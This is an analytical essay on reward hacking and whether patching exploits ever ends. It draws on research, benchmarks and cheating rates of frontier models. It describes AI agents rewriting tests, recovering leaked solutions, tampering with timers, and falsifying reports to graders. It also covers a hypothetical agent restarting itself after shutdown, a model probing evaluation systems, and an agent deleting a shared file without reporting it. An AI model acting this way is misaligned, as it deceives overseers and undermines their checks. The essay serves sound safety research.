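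In the boat race, fencing off the lagoon would stop the exploit only there, since the boat could still circle anywhere else that targets reappear. Rewarding each target only once per lap would remove the incentive to circle.

### What the argument assumes

Arbital lists three conditions for expecting this pattern. The AI must be searching for whatever meets its goal, so that blocking one route leads the search to another. The domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all the strategies near the blocked one. And the designer must be unable to specify exactly what counts as success.

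Board games show why these conditions matter. A designer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can check that none of the other eight squares is a near-substitute for it. Chess is too large for that kind of check, but a program can identify checkmate exactly, so designers don't have to keep patching the definition of winning.

The formula doesn't require the next strategy to resemble the blocked one, but Arbital predicts that it will, because whatever made the blocked strategy score well is probably true of similar strategies too. Training also usually changes an agent's behaviour gradually, so the agent is more likely to try variations on what it already does. Arbital also points out that when a government outlaws a profitable practice, people often adopt one that barely complies with the new law.

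Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a computer program that designed fleets for a naval war game in the early 1980s, did something similar. The rules required each side to keep some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so damaged ships could swap places with fresh ones. According to Lenat, the organisers changed the rules so that from 1982 the swap was no longer instantaneous, but the changes created more loopholes than they removed. Through one of the new loopholes, a fleet could still get a damaged ship out of the way by having it sink itself, so that it didn't reduce the fleet's agility.

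A companion page, *patch resistant*, gives two reasons why a problem may reappear after a simple repair. Sometimes the AI has a general reason to do what its designers want to prevent. For example, most goals are easier to achieve if nobody switches the AI off, so if designers penalise it for deleting its shutdown code, it might write new code that restarts it after a shutdown. In other cases the designer wants something complicated but rewards something simple, and the best way to earn the reward is rarely what the designer wanted. The flipped brick and the circling boat fit this second explanation, since neither agent was protecting itself. The page adds that a patch-resistant problem may still be solvable, though probably not by a naive repair.

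Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Arbital that the argument counts only against a particular kind of design. He thought maximising something while ruling out a few bad solutions looked "totally doomed", and that sensible people would not build advanced systems that way. Yudkowsky suspected the alternatives would also end up maximising something over a rich set of options. Christiano was discussing systems far more capable than today's coding agents, but some developers, including the Beam team, train coding agents in roughly the way he dismissed.

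### Learning what the patches have in common

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has suggested treating patches as examples from which an agent can learn a more general rule. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its designer forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue vase, then a red one, and the designer adds a patch each time. Armstrong wants the robot to learn what all these patches are meant to prevent and conclude that it shouldn't break vases. He hopes that an AI with enough varied patches to learn from could even infer very different restrictions, such as not imprisoning small children.

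Armstrong notes that even one patch requires some generalisation, because a rule about white vases has to apply in every room and every kind of light. The open question is how far an agent can generalise correctly. Vases are an easy case, because "vase" is a simpler category than "white, blue or red vase". For harder cases, Arbital argues that human values vary in so many independent ways that a set of labelled examples is unlikely to cover them.

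The agent might also learn the wrong rule. Designers write a patch only after noticing something they dislike, so "don't let anyone notice" fits the patches about as well as "don't break vases". Armstrong himself asks whether an AI could learn from patches without learning to manipulate the human who writes them.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, developed a practical method with a similar aim. They keep the designer's reward function and add a learned correction, g:

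repaired reward = proxy reward + g

The method trains an agent on the current reward, then a judge compares its attempts with those of a reference agent, which need not be very good. If the judge prefers an attempt that the proxy reward ranked lower, a neural network adjusts g, mainly by reducing the reward for the attempt the judge rejected. Then the cycle repeats. The judge only has to recognise a worse result, not name the exploit or describe its boundaries.

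The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks with known exploits. In one, a reward for average speed had led self-driving cars to block a motorway entrance so that other vehicles couldn't join. The method matched or outperformed every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch. But the preferences came from a simulated judge with access to the true reward, and real people would be less reliable. In another task, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, so the repair may have left something to exploit.

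### What happens when one exploit stops paying

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) blocked exploits to see what happened next. They trained a small language model to answer maths problems, with a second model judging the answers. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The small model rarely produced such answers on its own, so the researchers first trained it to produce 14 kinds occasionally.

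In two runs, the model could no longer use the exploit it had taken up in an earlier run with the same settings, and both times it took up a different one. The block delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300. In two further runs, the block was on the answer that the judge accepted most often, but the model had been exploiting a different answer and continued to do so.

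The researchers predicted which exploit would appear from how often the model already produced each kind of answer and how often the judge accepted it. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded exploits is

256 × (rate of production) × (rate of acceptance)

As a hypothetical example, if the judge accepts an answer 90% of the time but the model produces it only once in 1,000 attempts, that answer is rewarded about 0.2 times per step. If the judge accepts another answer 40% of the time and the model produces it in 4% of attempts, that answer is rewarded about 4 times per step. The model is therefore likely to adopt the second answer, although the first would bring more reward if the model used it regularly.

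This method predicted the exploit in three of the four runs with a block, while predicting the answer that the judge accepted most often would have been wrong in all four. In the one failure, the judge accepted the predicted answer 30% of the time, compared with 26% for all answers, so the model gained little by producing it. In these runs, the "nearest" strategy was one that the model already tried fairly often and that already earned reward, whether or not it resembled the blocked one. Two successful moves by a small model with planted exploits are limited evidence, but they fit the argument.

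An exploit can also fail without anyone blocking it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a coding model that could rewrite its own tests. The model's program failed the first tests it rewrote, so cheating earned little. The model switched to honest solutions, could not earn enough that way, and went back to rewriting tests with a different strategy. For this model, honest work was worth much less than the 80 points in the table.

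Even an ordinary coding task can have many neighbouring exploits. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents on a mixture of tasks, describes models that recovered official solutions from the project history, build folders, copies of the source code, packaged releases and software caches. In one early run, about 43% of the rewarded attempts on one set of tasks involved such copying. Blocking the command that displays the project history would have closed only one of these routes. The developers removed the leaks they had identified, which left agents less to find by any route.

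### Seventy-two simulated rule systems

SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems built by Liu and colleagues, adds a patch after every successful exploit. Thirty-two of the systems are real regulations, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets, as they stood before authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented and have planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those invented systems into fictional worlds.

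Each round has four steps:

1. A language model reads the rules, the scoring criteria and the patches so far, and writes six plans. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes.
2. A second language model works out which actions each plan involves, predicts the consequences and awards points.
3. A plan that violates a patch receives no reward. A valid plan receives more if it scores well compared with the others in its round, and more again if it beats the best score so far.
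4. The second model writes a patch for each successful exploit, in plain language, and adds it to the list for the next round.

Over ten rounds, the model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes in the 32 historical systems. In the system based on drug patents, it moved between strategies much as Yudkowsky's argument predicts. The first patch closed a loophole that let manufacturers hold up a generic competitor with repeated 30-month delays, which US law has restricted since 2003. The next patches limited payments to competitors for staying out of the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches restricted tactics such as reformulating a drug to extend its protection, which Congress has debated but not restricted. All these strategies keep cheaper drugs off the market for longer, and the patches did not change the points available for doing so.

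The 61.25% figure is less striking when compared with a simpler method. The same model found 53.75% of the historical loopholes when it wrote all 60 plans at once, without any training or patches in between. On the fictional systems, this simple sampling did better than training, 60.60% to 52.10%. The model may also have read about many of the historical loopholes before the experiment began.

Liu and colleagues then extended training to 100 rounds on five of the historical systems:

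| System | Loopholes found | Patches by the end | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The total number of loopholes was still rising at the end, although most systems reached their best scores early. The patches evidently reduced the reward from exploits but did not stop the model from finding new ones. This does not settle whether such a series would eventually end.

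Many of the patches targeted a plan's wording rather than the mechanism that made the plan work. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, later plans kept the same underlying exploit but described it so that it appeared to comply. These patches were like the rule about white vases, except that the model had to change only its description of the plan.

Larger penalties did not help much either. When the researchers multiplied the penalties in all the historical systems by factors from 0 to 20, larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on the share of loopholes that the model eventually found. One likely reason is that the penalties apply only to bad outcomes. In a system about social media, for example, a plan gains 1 point for every 1,000 views, loses 10 if the platform removes its content and loses 100 if the platform suspends the account. A plan that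 exploits the rules without triggering either outcome loses no points, however large the penalties are.

The experiment has important limits. The same language model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulated the consequences, wrote the patches and judged whether a plan matched a historical loophole. The patches may therefore have been weak as much because the model was poor at writing them as because the agent was resourceful. Human annotators agreed with the model on 93 of 100 sampled matches and with about 90% of its readings of which actions a plan involved, but neither check shows that a plan would work against a real regulator. Broad plans could also earn credit for several loopholes at once. One airline-ticket plan matched nine of the ten historical amendments.

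The agent might also have learned to exploit the simulator instead of the rules. To test this, Liu and colleagues asked the untrained model which of two plans the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent can learn through training to exploit a scorer without being able to predict the scorer's decisions when asked. The researchers present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real economic damage.

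### When penalties carried over

Penalties worked much better in Countdown-Code, the number puzzle of Khalifa and colleagues, where they sharply reduced cheating.

Switching to a neighbouring exploit would have gained the model nothing, because the penalty applied whenever it passed the test without solving the original puzzle. The model almost always cheated by rewriting the test to accept any answer, while a smaller model cheated by changing the target to a number it could reach. If the designers had protected only the test file, the model could still have changed the target.

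The effect extended to programming exercises on which the model had not trained. There, the model usually cheated by writing the answers to the visible tests directly into the program. Khalifa and colleagues found that as the penalty during puzzle training increased, the share of cheats among solutions that passed those tests fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on HumanEval, a standard set of short exercises, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on a harder set from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The original model's rate on HumanEval was 0.03, so the penalty prevented much, but not all, of the cheating that training would otherwise have encouraged.

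This looks like what Armstrong hoped for, since penalising one exploit reduced a different one elsewhere. But there may be a simpler explanation. Without the penalty, the model practised cheating throughout its training and carried the habit into new tasks. The penalty may have left it with a weaker habit, without teaching it any general rule against cheating.

Other work suggests that both exploits and remedies can spread. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nobody rewarded it for sycophancy. Measures against reward hacking also carried over between types of task, but less well when the types had little in common. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that reward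 hacking can persist when the exploit takes a new form.

### Why the two experiments differ

Some of the disagreement comes from a difference in measures. SocioHack's main figure is the share of known loopholes that the model found at least once, while Countdown-Code's is how often the model cheated. In SocioHack, a loophole used once in 60 attempts counts as much as one used in every attempt, so penalties could have made exploitation much rarer without changing the main figure.

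The penalties also differed in scope. In Countdown-Code, a simple check catches every exploit, so the designer can penalize all cheating without listing its forms. SocioHack's patches listed particular exploits in ordinary language, and its penalties applied only to certain outcomes. Nobody had an exact test of whether a plan defeated the purpose of a regulation.

The models also had different alternatives to exploiting. The Countdown-Code model could earn full reward on many of the puzzles by solving them honestly. In SocioHack, a plan received extra reward for beating the best score so far, and once an exploit had set that score, an honest plan would probably have struggled to beat it.

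Blocking an exploit does not guarantee that an agent will solve the task honestly, even when it can. Khalifa and colleagues also told the model not to modify the test. The instruction lowered cheating, but a stricter version reduced the model's success at the real puzzle to zero.

An agent can move only to an exploit it tries. About 1.2% of the examples used to prepare the Countdown-Code model contained cheating. When the researchers removed these examples before training, exploitation stayed near zero, even though the loophole remained and carried no penalty. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that the next exploit depends partly on how often the model already produces it. It also means a designer can sometimes prevent an exploit without changing the reward.

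### Fault for the second exploit

A neighbouring exploit is usually better evidence of designer fault than the original, because the designer has already seen how the agent earned the reward. For example, if the repaired brick rule had still rewarded the arm for leaning a brick on its end, the patch would have been too narrow, and the designer would probably have found the problem by thinking for a few minutes after the flip.

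Some neighbouring exploits are harder to find. Zhong and colleagues describe a speed test that divides a reference program's running time by that of the agent's program. An agent can cheat by interfering with the timer or by slowing down the reference program. In 49 attempts on one task without access to the grading code, no agent tried to slow the reference program, though agents that could read the code did so twice. A designer can read their own grading code, and anyone who has just seen an agent falsify one part of a ratio has good reason to check the other. But an investigator who knows both exploits should be careful about calling the second one obvious.

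A narrow patch can also be a reasonable choice, because broader ones are more likely to reject honest work. When Zhong and colleagues repaired 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, a new check blocked fake results but also rejected legitimate changes to the method. A designer who chose the narrower patch after weighing this trade-off has taken more care than one who just blocked the last exploit.

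In other cases, the agent moves to another exploit because the designer left the incentive in place, not because the patch was too narrow. If cheating still earns a reward of 100 and honest work earns 80, the designer should expect the agent to look for another way to cheat, even if nobody can predict which one. Whether the designer is at fault for leaving the incentive depends on whether they could have changed it. A team that trains coding agents can often delete leaked answers or run the grading program somewhere the agent can't reach. A drug regulator has less freedom, because the profit from keeping competitors out is the reward that a patent is supposed to provide.

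Even when a better repair exists, it may take time. A team that blocks one route to a leaked answer overnight, so that training can continue, has done nothing wrong if it deletes the remaining copies of the answer the following week. If it does not delete them and an agent reaches one by another route a month later, the team cannot say that it did not know where to look.

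## Does repeated patching come to an end?

A designer who patches one exploit after another may be getting closer to a sound reward function if there are a limited number of flaws and each patch removes some of them. If new exploits keep appearing, the designer may have to keep patching for as long as training continues. Each patch could be a single line in either case, so the ease of patching doesn't show which situation the designer is in.

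### A shrinking stock or a steady supply

On the first model, a reward function and its environment contain a fixed number of flaws, and each patch removes one for good. Software engineers use models of this kind to decide when to stop testing a program. In the simplest ones, the failure rate is proportional to the number of faults left, so it drops with every repair. If there are N flaws at the start and each round of training exposes a share p of those that remain, the expected number of new exploits in round t is

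N × p × (1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹

which shrinks towards zero.

In the second model, new flaws keep appearing. A stronger agent can carry out exploits that a weaker one could not, a new task brings a new grading program, and a patch can contain a mistake. If these sources add a fixed number of flaws per round, the number of discoveries per round eventually settles at that number.

Suppose there are 100 flaws at the start and each round exposes 20% of those present. The table shows the expected number of new exploits if no flaws are added and if five are added after every round.

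| Round | Fixed stock | Five new flaws per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The two columns are hard to tell apart for the first few rounds, so a falling number of patches early in a project is weak evidence that patching will end.

Patching can end even if the patches introduce new flaws. If each patch fixes one flaw and adds q new ones on average, clearing the original 100 and all those added along the way takes about 100 ÷ (1 − q) patches, which is 125 if q is 0.2 and 200 if it is 0.5. The designer eventually finishes unless q reaches 1.

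On the other hand, a fixed stock of flaws can take a very long time to run out. If there are 10,000 flaws, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning up in any round, the designer finds about one per round at first and still finds about 0.9 per round after 1,000 rounds. In a project of ordinary length, that would look like a steady supply. In SocioHack, the number of loopholes was still rising after 100 rounds, which could fit either a fixed stock or a steady supply.

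A long enough record can still favour one model over the other:

| Feature of the record | Fixed stock | Steady supply |
|---|---|---|
| New exploits for the same amount of searching | Become rarer | Level off, or jump when a new agent, task or tool arrives |
| Severity | No reason to rise over time | May rise as agents become more capable, even at a constant rate |
| Causes | Seldom repeat, if patches remove the cause | Often trace back to a recent change, including an earlier patch |

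The amount of auditing matters because a team that halves it will record fewer exploits whichever model is right. If the same cause keeps coming back in code that nobody has changed, the most likely explanation is that the patches were too narrow.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer can safely optimise a proxy reward. Write J(π) for the total reward that an agent can expect if it follows policy π. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

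J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score but makes the real result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that pays 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable. A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable, because it pays more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

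The first proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose the robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic only if it lands heads. Its expected reward is 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. If it cleans only the kitchen instead, it earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The coin toss therefore scores higher under the proxy, even though the owner would prefer a clean kitchen.

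Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may act at random), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one is trivial, giving every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Random policies allow those frequencies to vary smoothly in every direction, so unless the two sums always rise and fall together, some small change will raise one and lower the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum under the proxy does not avoid the problem. With a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, as it did for the robot without a coin.

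A designer who keeps changing the reward will therefore never reach a useful proxy that is safe in this strict sense, unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. But exploits may still stop appearing. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking, and say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of policies even if the difference between them is tiny or no training run would ever reach them. It also counts good behaviour that the proxy undervalues, even if the agent is very unlikely to discover it, such as a solution to climate change for an agent learning to wash dishes. The robot with the coin is also a mild case, because training on its proxy would lead it to clean both the attic and the bedroom, which is worth 2 to the owner.

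The theorem is therefore compatible with both models of patching. It rules out a perfect proxy but does not give the rate at which agents will find the remaining flaws. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to prevent hacking by limiting the policies available to the agent or how hard it optimises. Deleting leaked answers from a coding environment takes the first approach, removing some of the policies that exploited the reward while leaving infinitely many others.

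### Is reward hacking an equilibrium?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) reach the stronger conclusion that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, not a bug that designers can correct. They adapt an economic model in which an employer can measure only part of an employee's work.

In their version, the work has N qualities, and the evaluator measures only K of them. The agent has a limited amount of effort and divides it according to these weights:

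- measured quality: λ × (reward weight) + (1 − λ) × (true weight)
- unmeasured quality: (1 − λ) × (true weight)

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the evaluator's signal, rather than the designer's real purpose, drives the agent. The agent neglects unmeasured qualities because they lose weight relative to measured ones.

Suppose a coding agent divides 100 units of effort between correctness, which the evaluator measures, and readability, which it does not. The designer values the two equally, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. If λ is 0.5 and the reward weight for correctness equals its true weight, the agent spends 80 units on correctness and 20 on readability. The total value of its work is about 5% lower than with the 50–50 split the designer wants.

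This agent has written correct code that is harder to read than it should be, which is different from earning a high score without doing the task. Wang and Huang's "reward hacking" therefore includes ordinary neglect, and their first result could hold even if no agent ever rewrote a test.

The result also describes a single period, not a sequence of patches. If N stays the same and the designer starts measuring one more quality after each failure, the unmeasured qualities run out after N − K patches, as in the fixed-stock model. Wang and Huang accept that their argument does not apply when an evaluator covers every quality. They think this is technically possible in formal verification, where a program proves that code meets its specification, but unrealistic for AI in general.

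A second result is meant to show that N keeps growing. Each tool an agent can use adds at least one quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact, since the agent can use each correctly and still combine them badly. If every pair interacts, 10 tools add at least 55 qualities and 100 tools add at least 5,050. An evaluator with five measurements per tool would cover up to 50 of the 55, but at most 500 of the 5,050, or about 10%. As long as the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, coverage falls towards zero. Wang and Huang infer that hacking becomes more severe without limit.

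The growth in unmeasured qualities is plausible, but the inference about severity doesn't follow from their formula. If the evaluator measures nothing, every quality keeps the same fraction of its true weight, and the agent divides its effort exactly as the designer wants. In a version of the coding example with many equally valuable qualities, the loss is about 5% when the evaluator measures half of them and only about 0.5% when it measures 1%. The conclusion does hold if the same total reward is concentrated on ever fewer qualities, since the loss at 1% is then about 80%. This may well happen in practice, but it is an extra assumption.

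The number of measurements is also a poor guide to coverage. Wang and Huang count an overall score as one measurement, however sophisticated the evaluator. But in their model the designer's objective is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, so an evaluator whose score equalled that sum would cause no distortion. In the Countdown-Code puzzles, one yes-or-no check on the original problem catches every exploit.

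Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they suggest testing whether the qualities that nobody evaluates get worse when the same model is given more tools. The repair process itself may also create new flaws. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes agents and evaluators that adapt to each other during training and often settle on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them.

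### When a repaired reward settles

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who repair a reward by comparing the trained agent with a reference agent, offer some theoretical support for the opposite view. They suggest that even a reward that leads to very poor behaviour may need correcting at only a few points, which would mean it has a small, fixed number of flaws.

If training on the repaired reward produces the same policy twice in a row, that policy provably does at least as well under the true reward as the reference policy. By then, the judge has already compared the two policies' attempts, and the current correction agrees with all of those comparisons. If the reference policy were better under the true reward, the repaired reward would score it higher, and training would not have settled on a different policy.

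The proof assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and who compares every possible attempt by one policy with every possible attempt by the other. It also assumes that training finds the best policy for each repaired reward. The theorem does not guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing.

Matching a reference policy also achieves much less than removing every exploit, since the reference policy may be poor. One of the test tasks is to water tomatoes on a grid, but the proxy counts dry tomatoes as watered whenever the agent stands at a sprinkler. The reference agent waters only some of the plants. An agent that watered the same number and then went to the sprinkler could match the reference agent's true reward while still collecting reward for plants it had left dry. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the repaired reward is unhackable relative to a list of two policies, and that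 guarantee no longer applies once a third is added.

The experiments went better than the theorem guarantees. Agents trained on the repaired rewards outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks, although the simulated judge made some errors. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, but not the insulin task, longer training on the finished repair maintained or improved performance, so the agent apparently found no damaging new exploit in those two tasks.

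Patching is most likely to end when the tasks stay fixed, as these did. KernelBench's tasks also stayed fixed, and repairs there stopped even a stronger model's attacks.

### Attacks on software that was already patched

Software security has a longer record of patching against opponents who keep looking for flaws. Google's Project Zero team studies zero-days, flaws that attackers know about before a fix is available. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, reported that 25% of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. Stone (2022) found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days from the first half of 2022 were variants of bugs that had already been patched. iTnews' *Poor patching creates easy zero-day vulnerability reuse* reports that four of the 18 were variants of flaws from the previous year, and that many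 fixes blocked the demonstrated attack without removing its root cause.

Variants that a patch missed were often in the program all along, so these counts are mainly evidence of narrow patches, not of a steady supply of flaws. Stone judged that more thorough patching and testing could have prevented all nine. The share of variants is also weak evidence of the total number of attacks. If unrelated flaws became harder to find, variants would make up a larger share even as attacks became rarer. Beer (2022), also at Project Zero, attributes the pattern to attackers taking the path of least resistance. An agent similarly tends to move to the nearest unblocked strategy.

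A flaw can return after it has been fixed. In a separate post, Stone (2022) traces a 2022 attack to a bug in Apple's Safari browser that developers had fixed in 2013 and reintroduced in 2016. A reward designer could make the same mistake by rewriting a grading program without testing it against past exploits.

The comparison is limited by its small sample of eighteen cases, which includes only detected attacks. Also, human attackers can study a patch for clues about what it missed, while an agent in training usually encounters only the patched environment.

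### Cheating rates in 2026

If exploits were becoming scarcer, newer AI models should cheat less often. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models from several developers exploiting bugs in scoring code, even though the models disavowed such strategies when asked. More than a year later, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still found that agents often cheat, sometimes despite instructions not to.

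In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published figures on cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any attempt at a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the testing software. All five models attempted such shortcuts. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs each: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

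With 475 runs, a rate of 12.6% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the three OpenAI models show no clear improvement. AISI likewise found no clear trend with capability, and treats the rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. It also warns that cheating could do more damage as models become more capable, even if the rate stays the same. A configuration error had made one test impossible to solve, and a model taking it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed because those systems were secure.

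In December, the safety company Gray Swan published much lower rates for some newer models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's rates with others from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
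| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent tasked with freeing up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), but they cannot explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

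The 12.6% and 0.8% figures come from tests with different tasks and definitions, so they do not establish a decline. Within Gray Swan's results, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though the Google models may not be of comparable size. These models faced the same scenarios, so the differences do not come from patches to the tasks. Developers can apparently make exploits rarer by changing how the agent behaves, even when the flaws remain. If that behaviour extends to new tasks, a steady supply of flaws matters much less.

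There is some evidence that patching only partly succeeds. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes to the environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (a relative reduction of 87.7%), which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without making the models less successful at the tasks. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. The paper suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model is able to find an honest solution. Developers keep giving agents harder tasks, so exploits that seemed to have gone may return.

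Exploits can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier submissions. A low rate of cheating by an agent working alone may therefore not predict how a group will behave, and rejecting one agent's exploit may not stop others from copying it.

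### Fewer exploits or better awareness of the grader?

A model might cheat less because it has learned to do tasks as intended, or because it has learned when cheating will count against it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model cheats in 8% of runs when it thinks nobody is checking for cheating and never when it thinks someone is. If it recognises 90% of tests as checks, its measured rate will be 0.8%, while its rate outside tests could be ten times higher.

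Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the Python programming language, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The "grader gap" is

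(share of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the grader prefers loops)

If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points. Setting the grader against another authority helps rule out simpler explanations. For example, a model might use list comprehensions more often because it had read a lot about them, but that would affect both copies.

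The researchers applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, which were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. To check the measure, they tried it on a model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had deliberately trained to exploit rewards. That model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

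They then tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish the work. The late version of o3 was much more likely than the early one to adjust its honesty to what it believed the grader rewarded. The result was similar in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model like this could score well on a safety test just because it had worked out that the test rewarded honesty. Penalising it for cheating might likewise change its beliefs about graders without changing its aims.

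This does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate comes from awareness of the grader, because the experiment used unfinished versions of an older model, and the safety training they lacked may have changed how later models behave. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway, which is evidence against the idea that models cheat only when they think they can hide it.

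Developers could get better evidence by applying the two-copy test to a model that now rarely cheats. One copy would learn that graders reward a finished task however the agent finishes it, and the other would learn that graders reward honest failure. If both copies rarely cheated, even on tasks too hard for them to solve honestly, that would be good evidence that the model had stopped looking for exploits. If only the second copy rarely cheated, the exploits could return whenever a new task or grader changed the model's beliefs about what earns reward.

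## When exploits keep appearing, who or what is at fault?

A single flaw in a reward function may come from carelessness or bad luck, but luck doesn't explain much when a company patches hundreds of flaws over several years. The designers may be careless, the organisation may build training environments faster than it can check them, or reinforcement learning may keep producing exploits whoever is in charge. The last two causes are structural, because the flaws would keep coming even if the company replaced all its designers.

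### Where the flaws cluster

If careless individuals are the cause, a few authors should account for an unusual share of the flaws. Suppose 20 people each write 50 environments, and 10% of the environments are flawed. The average author then has five flawed environments, and chance alone would seldom give any of the 20 people more than 12. If one author had 20 flawed environments, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but that person might have taken on the hardest tasks.

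Under the same invented numbers, one flaw is weak evidence about its author. If each environment has a 10% chance of a flaw, someone who writes 50 has only about a 0.5% chance of producing none with a flaw (0.9⁵⁰). A manager who treated every flaw as a sign of carelessness would eventually blame almost the whole team.

If the organisation is overloaded, flaws should become more common as output rises, and they should cluster in kinds of task that nobody reviews or in code that many teams share. Suppose a company builds 50 environments a week, of which 10% are flawed, and its reviewers can check 60 a week and catch 90% of the flaws. One flawed environment reaches training every two weeks. If output doubles but the number of reviewers doesn't, 40 environments a week go unchecked. About 4.6 flawed environments then reach training each week, about nine times as many, even though the designers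 are as careful as before.

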